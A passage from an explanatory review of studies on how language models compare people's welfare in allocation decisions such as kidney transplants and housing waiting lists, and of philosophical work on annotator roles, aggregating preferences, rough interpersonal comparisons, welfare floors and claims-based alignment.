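This conclusion depends heavily on the labels. As defined, equal distribution concerns whether a therapy costing, say, $2 million a year is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. Suppose the therapy would give Ann five more years of life, while the same money would give 50 other patients one more year each. Refusing the therapy spreads the money more evenly, but it also produces 50 years of life instead of five. A model that refused it might be following equal distribution or maximizing total years of life. The cases also include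 no human choices for comparison, so they can't show whether doctors or patients would have chosen differently.

The value that models chose was strongly associated with who was making the decision in the case (0.504 on a scale from 0 to 1) and only weakly with which model answered (0.067). When the patient's wishes were an option, three GPT models had 5.7 times higher odds of choosing them if an individual was deciding than if a committee was. However, the researchers didn't change the decision-maker while keeping the rest of the case the same. Nearly all the cases that offered justice involved a committee, so justice was probably offered alongside the patient's wishes more often when a committee was deciding. GPT-4.1 also wrote the cases, and its assumptions about what committees decide may have shaped them.

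*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite preference, for efficiency over equality. In its simulation, 20 models handed out tasks one at a time to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. The researchers treated each task as a job opportunity and each recipient's number of tasks as its welfare. They measured efficiency by successful answers relative to their cost, which rose with answer length. Their equality score is 1 when every recipient gets the same number of tasks and close to 0 when one gets nearly all. The overall score multiplies equality by efficiency. The table compares the best and worst models with three simple rules.

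| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Highest returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues call most of the models utilitarian, but the name doesn't fit well. If welfare is the number of tasks a recipient gets, each task adds the same amount to total welfare whoever gets it. The models that favoured able recipients were favouring output, and even the most efficient model was less than 60% as efficient as the rule that followed past returns. Choosing at random scored higher overall than 15 of the 20 models. Some of the weaker models, including GPT-5-High, relied too much on recipients' initial ratings and too little on their performance.

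Small changes to the instructions affected how much output the models gave up for equality in the simulation. When the researchers limited explanations to one sentence, DeepSeek-V3's equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising rewards for equal allocations, or threatening penalties for unequal ones, raised the equality score by an average of 0.08 across ten models. The simulation is weak evidence about how the models would treat people, because people's welfare isn't a count of tasks.

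### Can a model rank a whole waiting list?

Housing offices usually have to rank hundreds of people. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small models compare pairs of households from homelessness records in St. Louis. The records covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, all assessed with versions of the VI-SPDAT questionnaire. A fourth test used 500 emergency department patients. The models compared about 40% of the possible pairs, and a standard method turned their answers into a ranking.

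Pokharel and colleagues measured two kinds of consistency. Within one run, they counted the trios of people among whom a model's choices were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A). For a long list, the consistency score is about 1 − 4r, where r is the share of trios that are circular. Choosing by coin toss would make a quarter of the trios circular, for a score of 0, while 5% circular trios would give a score of 0.8. They also checked how closely the final rankings from two complete runs agreed.

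The Llama model had the fewest circular trios in all four datasets. The Qwen model produced the most stable rankings in all four, even though it was the least consistent within a run in three of them. A stable ranking can therefore hide many contradictory comparisons, which the ranking method resolves in the same way each time. A household's place in the queue then depends partly on that method as well as on the model's judgments of need.

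The share of circular trios stayed about the same as the list grew. Pokharel and colleagues take this as a sign that the language models' errors don't follow Bradley–Terry, because in their version of that model the share falls quickly. But they drew the shorter lists at random from the longer ones, and a random trio is on average just as likely to be circular in a short list as in the full one, so the share would have stayed constant for any judge, including one that followed Bradley–Terry exactly.

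Neither measure can show whether a ranking is right. A model that always put men ahead of women, and ranked each group by age, would score perfectly on both.

### Where do the comparisons come from?

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Developers then train it further, often on annotators' choices and sometimes on written rules about how it should behave. A preference for Japanese lives or for random allocation could come from any of these stages, and none of these studies separates their effects.

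Mazeika and colleagues suggest pretraining as the cause. They found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, and different developers train on much of the same text. But developers also use similar methods after pretraining and want similar behaviour from their models, which could produce the same convergence. Trhlik and colleagues also favour pretraining, because context affected models that came from three countries and had different internal designs. But all five models had also received further training after pretraining, which could explain this result too.

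Hosseini and colleagues consider whether training on human feedback explains the random choices, since annotators may mark down answers that seem discriminatory. They accept that it may contribute but doubt that it is the whole explanation, because the models actively call allocation by behaviour unfair and choose randomly more often when they use extended reasoning. Neither observation rules out training, which can teach a model a principle as well as a habit of avoiding controversy. If annotators' choices are the source, the annotators need not have compared patients, since a model could apply what it learned from complaints about prejudice to a question about kidneys.

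There is better evidence that further training *can* change the comparisons. Dickerson and colleagues collected 40 kidney allocation decisions from each of 132 people. They trained four models on the first 30 from each person (3,960 in total) and had them predict the remaining ten. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58.0% accuracy to 76.7%, close to the 77.6% of a simple decision tree. Before training, the models chose lighter drinkers less often than people did, and patients with fewer dependents more often. Training moved both rates closer to people's.

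Mazeika and colleagues did something similar with simulated citizens. They had a language model answer questions as people with profiles drawn from US census data, then trained a smaller model to match the answers. The smaller model's agreement with the simulated majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. These experiments show that training on choices can change a model's comparisons, but not that annotators' choices produced the comparisons in the original models. Researchers could test whether they did by asking one model the same questions after pretraining, after training on annotators' choices and after training on written rules.

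None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and there is little reason to assume those models compare people more consistently. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest Llama model was the least sensitive.

Even after Dickerson and colleagues trained the models directly on people's kidney choices, including coin flips, the models didn't learn when people see a tie. They started to flip coins, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient. When a person had flipped a coin, the models picked a patient more than 75% of the time.

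## Who should decide how much one person's welfare counts against another's?

If a language model tosses a coin between two patients when people would have favoured one of them, the hospital can call this a mistake only if it accepts people's choices as the standard. Whether it should do so depends on why it asked people to choose. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide evidence, or exercise authority of their own. Coyne writes about chatbots, but a hospital that asks annotators to choose between Ann and Ben also has to know which role it has given them. The role determines whether the hospital may overrule the annotators and whether they have to include patients.

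### Extension, evidence or authority

Annotators who stand in for a transplant committee should choose as the committee would. The committee can overrule any answer, and it has no reason to recruit patients or a cross-section of the public as annotators. OpenAI used annotators this way to train its language model InstructGPT in 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they treated less than 75% agreement with their own choices as a reason to reject an applicant. One advantage of this approach is that the committee remains responsible for the decisions, because the annotators only save it time.

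Annotators who provide evidence need to know something that the hospital doesn't. Dialysis patients, for example, know what life on dialysis is like, and Coyne cites the view that often only people in a given situation can anticipate how a decision will harm them. To collect this evidence, the hospital needs to ask many kinds of patient, but it doesn't need to include them in proportion to their numbers. It may overrule them when it has better evidence, for instance about how long a transplant will last.

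Asking more people improves the evidence only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose eleven people independently judge whether Ann or Ben is worse off. The majority will be right about 75% of the time if each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 25% of the time if a common misconception about dialysis lowers that chance to 40%.

A group with authority can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer, and the hospital then has a reason to follow the group's decision even if the hospital disagrees. Coyne argues that a lone annotator lacks this authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers have agreed to let them decide. If the designers dropped the members who disagreed with them, the group would lose the basis for its authority.

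But a random sample may leave out the people with the most at stake. If one person in 1,000 needs a kidney, a panel of 300 has a 74% chance of including none of them. Coyne mentions the view that small groups should have some influence even when their numbers wouldn't earn it. A hospital could apply this view by reserving places on the panel for patients. Patients have an interest in the result, but this is a weaker objection to giving them a vote than to relying on their testimony, since nobody expects voters to be disinterested.

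Coyne recommends splitting the annotators' task into parts and choosing a role for each. The table shows how a hospital might do this.

| Question | Role | Whom to ask | When the hospital may overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long would each patient live with and without a transplant? | Evidence | Doctors, with past records | When it has better evidence |
| What is a year on dialysis like? | Evidence | A wide range of dialysis patients | When it has better evidence, which will be rare |
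| How much should being worse off count against gaining more? | Authority | A representative panel with places for patients | Only within limits it set beforehand |

The panel in the last row can decide that a unit of Ann's welfare should count for more than a unit of Ben's, but its vote doesn't change how unpleasant Ben's dialysis is. If Robbins was correct that no evidence can connect Ann's scale with Ben's, the panel also chooses the exchange rate between the two scales.

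Coyne warns that designers who confuse the roles can mislead people about who is responsible. A hospital might choose annotators because they agree with its committee, then announce that the public had decided. It would seem to have handed over responsibility but would still control the decision. The US lung committee surveyed the community and then set its own weights. This was consistent if the committee wanted evidence of opinion, but not if it had given the participants authority to decide.

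### Combining comparisons that conflict

Patients and panel members will disagree, and somebody has to combine their answers. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) consider preferences such as wanting to be Ann on dialysis rather than Ben on dialysis. They look for a rule that combines everybody's rankings of such lives into a single ranking of who is better off.

The most cautious rule ranks one life at least as high as another only if everyone on the panel does. With a large panel, it settles very few comparisons. Even if each of 300 people had only a 1% chance of dissenting, independently of the others, all of them would agree only about 5% of the time.

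Greaves and Lederman prove that many other rules have the same weakness. They keep Arrow's conditions of unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but don't require the rule to compare every pair of lives. The rule must treat people alike, and if it ranks Ann as better off than Ben and Ben as better off than Cara, it must rank Ann as better off than Cara. If preferences can vary widely enough, these conditions give everyone a veto, so the rule can't rank Ben as better off than Ann if even one person would rather be Ann.

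The proof uses an earlier theorem by Weymark, which shows that without the condition of equal treatment, exactly one group can settle every comparison when its members agree, and each member has a veto. If this group left somebody out, then under a rule that treats people alike, swapping that person with a member would give a second group with the same powers. There can be only one such group, so it must include everybody.

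Treating people alike still allows Ann's preferences to count for more than Ben's when comparing two ways her own life might go, as long as Ben's count for more in the same way when the comparison is about his life. This is close to what Harsanyi's principle of acceptance requires, but it doesn't remove the vetoes.

Greaves and Lederman advise defenders of extended preferences to give up independence, because they know of no good argument for it in this setting. They suggest starting from the Kemeny–Young rule. If nine annotators each ranked three patients from worst off to best off, this rule would pick the ranking that conflicts with the fewest of the annotators' judgements about pairs of patients.

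| Annotators | Worst off | Middle | Best off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ann | Ben | Cara |
| 3 | Ben | Cara | Ann |
| 2 | Cara | Ann | Ben |

Majorities think that Ann is worse off than Ben (6 to 3), Ben is worse off than Cara (7 to 2), and Cara is worse off than Ann (5 to 4). These judgements are circular. The ranking Ann, Ben, Cara (worst off first) conflicts with 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 judgements, and every other ranking conflicts with at least 12, so the rule ranks Ann as the worst off. But if Ben left the waiting list, the rule would rank Cara as worse off than Ann.

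Voting theorists have defended independence by arguing that rules without it can be manipulated. Greaves and Lederman set this argument aside because they are asking what makes one life better than another, not how to act on people's reports. A hospital has only the reports, so it can't ignore the risk of manipulation. In the example, the three annotators in the second row could have the kidney go to Cara instead of Ann by claiming that Cara is worse off than Ben.

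Greaves and Lederman don't offer a finished rule. They would want a version that uses utilities, since rankings can't compare gains, and they think extended preferences fail as an account of welfare for other reasons. They also find it highly plausible that some pairs of lives can't be compared. Even if a theory of welfare can leave those pairs unranked, a hospital still has to decide which patient gets the kidney.

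### Rough comparisons

In 1970, Sen suggested a position between comparing people's welfare exactly and not comparing it at all. Pivato (2010) recounts Sen's example in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Sen asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned outweighed the losses of all the other Romans, which we can answer without knowing exactly how Nero's welfare compares with a baker's.

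In Sen's model, the welfare weights can vary within a range, and a comparison is accepted only if it holds for every weight in that range. For example, one unit of Ann's welfare might be worth anywhere from half a unit to two units of Ben's.

| Ann's gain | Ann's gain in Ben's units | Ben's gain | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 to 8 | 1 | Ann |
| 4 | 2 to 8 | 5 | Undecided |
| 4 | 2 to 8 | 9 | Ben |

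If the exchange rate could be any positive number, a hospital could rank two options only when all the patients agreed. An exact rate would settle every case, but how precise the rate must be depends on the patients. In the middle row, Ann comes out ahead only if one unit of her welfare counts for more than 1.25 units of Ben's, so narrowing the range to between 0.9 and 1.2 would be enough to favour Ben.

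Pivato argues that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to fund disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague. Rough comparisons probably settle fewer cases in organ allocation, because everyone on the waiting list is seriously ill. If patients' gains were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the range in the table would leave half of all pairs of patients undecided. If every gain were between 5 and 10, it would leave almost all pairs undecided.

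The range also needs a source. The five sets of health weights in the fourth section, for example, would give a range in which one year of terminal illness counts as much as 1.6 to about 100 years of mild infection.

A hospital could similarly use the lowest and highest exchange rates that its annotators accept. But one extreme annotator could then leave most comparisons undecided. If someone insisted that Ben feels everything ten times as intensely as Ann, a unit of her welfare might be worth as little as a tenth of a unit of his, and the hospital could no longer say whether a gain of 4 for her outweighs a gain of 1 for him. Excluding that opinion is sensible, but whoever excludes it is helping to decide how Ann's welfare counts against Ben's.

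### What to do with undecided cases

In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) suggests that when a comparison of people's welfare is undecided, there may be a true comparison that nobody knows, or there may be no fact to discover.

In the first situation, the hospital has a reason to refer the case to someone who can learn more, such as a doctor who can ask Ben how he copes with dialysis. In the second, the doctor has nothing to find out about the exchange rate, so a referral may only mean that the doctor decides based on personal sympathies.

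The hospital might try to avoid both problems by averaging the possible exchange rates, but the result depends on whose unit it uses. Suppose one of Ann's units is equally likely to be worth half a unit or two units of Ben's. The average is 1.25, so her gain of 4 is worth 5 of his units on average, which equals his gain of 5, and the patients tie. But one of Ben's units is also worth 1.25 of Ann's on average, so his gain is worth 6.25 of her units, and he wins.

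Drawing lots doesn't require an exchange rate and gives both patients an equal chance. Its drawback is that the kidney will sometimes go to the patient who would gain less, but that can happen only if there is a fact about who would gain more.

A hospital could also settle undecided cases by another principle, such as waiting time, but unlike with ties, this can rank patients in a circle. Suppose Ann would gain 4, Ben 6 and Cara 9, with the same range of exchange rates for every pair. It is undecided whether Ben gains more than Ann or Cara more than Ben, but Cara clearly gains more than Ann because even half of 9 is more than 4. If Ann has waited longest and Cara the least, using waiting time for the undecided pairs puts Ann ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Cara and Cara ahead of Ann. The hospital can avoid this by first removing anyone who clearly gains less than another patient. That leaves Ben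 and Cara, and Ben gets the kidney because he has waited longer.

The best policy is probably to refer a case only when someone could find relevant information in time, and otherwise to use a published tiebreaker or a lottery. An explicit range at least identifies the undecided cases. Language models trained on people's choices about kidney allocation failed to identify them.

### A minimum for everyone

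Even with an exact exchange rate between people's welfare, maximising the total can leave one person with a heavy loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising the total while keeping every annotator's welfare at or above a floor. Zero on their scale is the welfare an annotator would get from a model that chose between the two options at random.

Suppose nine dialysis patients each value an evening session 1 point more than a morning session, while Ben values it 4 points less. The clinic chooses what share of its sessions to hold in the evening, and choosing at random would put half of them there.

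| Floor | Evening sessions | Ben's welfare | Each other patient's welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −2 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| −1 | 75% | −1 | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A floor gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. With either floor in the table, Ben's weight rises from 1 to 2.25, so his loss of 4 counts as 9, which equals the other patients' combined gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each further rise in the floors reduces total welfare by at least as much as an equal earlier rise.

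A floor can reduce average welfare less when a model faces many different questions, because the model can follow Ben's preferences on those that matter most to him. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors using 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot answers. Without a floor, both ordinary pooling and maximising total welfare left some people worse off than random choice would have. Floors prevented this, but higher floors lowered average welfare. The loss was due to a small number of people whose floors affected the result.

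A floor still depends on how the hospital compares people. If Ben's numbers double, a floor of −1 protects him more strictly, and the share of evening sessions falls from 75% to 62.5%. A floor of 0 doesn't change, but the total that the unit maximises above it still depends on how each person's numbers are scaled. Zero also has to mean something similar for each person, but a random choice might be a mild nuisance for one and a disaster for another. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a floor that limits each person's loss to a fraction of their own best possible result. This floor is also unaffected by doubling Ben's numbers, but like the zero-one rule, it treats everybody's best possible result as equally important.

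In the kidney data, such floors protect the annotators' preferences about patients rather than the patients. Suppose that without a transplant, Ann's welfare would be at 2 and Ben's at 5. A hospital that wanted to keep patients above a floor of 3 would give the kidney to Ann. But adding 10 to her numbers would put both patients above the floor even without a transplant. And if both would fall below the floor without a transplant, one kidney couldn't protect them both.

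### Claims instead of welfare

Another response is to stop basing allocation on welfare comparisons. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated and agreed on. They object to maximising combined preferences partly because these may not reflect people's welfare or what is morally acceptable. They also argue that current training methods wrongly treat judgements about a particular standard as overall preferences.

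Developers building a kidney allocator on this view might ask annotators which patient's case is more urgent under an agreed definition, instead of which patient they would choose. Annotators' disapproval of drinking would then be much less likely to affect the result, unless the definition mentioned drinking.

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling similarly describe AI alignment as the fair treatment of claims. In the kidney case, Ann and Ben might each have a claim based on need, years of waiting or a past organ donation. A hospital that follows this approach tries to give the patient who misses out a reason they could accept, and it may not be enough to say that total welfare was higher because the other patient got the kidney. The approach also gives patients a say in the standard because the result affects them.

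Only one of Ann and Ben can have the kidney, so the hospital has to decide whose claim is stronger. If it chooses Ann because she is closer to death, it makes something close to a level comparison. If it chooses Ben because a transplant would do more for him, it makes a gain comparison. Pivato raises a similar problem for theories that replace welfare with a list of goods such as health, wealth and freedom. Even if each item is easy to measure, somebody has to combine them into an index and justify using the same index for people with very different goals.

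This reply is strong against anyone who hopes to rank every claim by need or benefit without comparing people's welfare, but weaker against claims based on promises, taking turns or past donations, which need not refer to welfare at all. Claims based on need may also require only rough comparisons. Saving one person from death outweighs sparing another a minor inconvenience at any plausible exchange rate, so the hard cases are again those in which both patients have a lot at stake.

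In those cases, the people affected may not agree on a standard either. Giving urgency more weight favors a patient who will die this month over one who could live another 20 years with a transplant. If they can't agree, the hospital needs someone with the authority to choose the standard.
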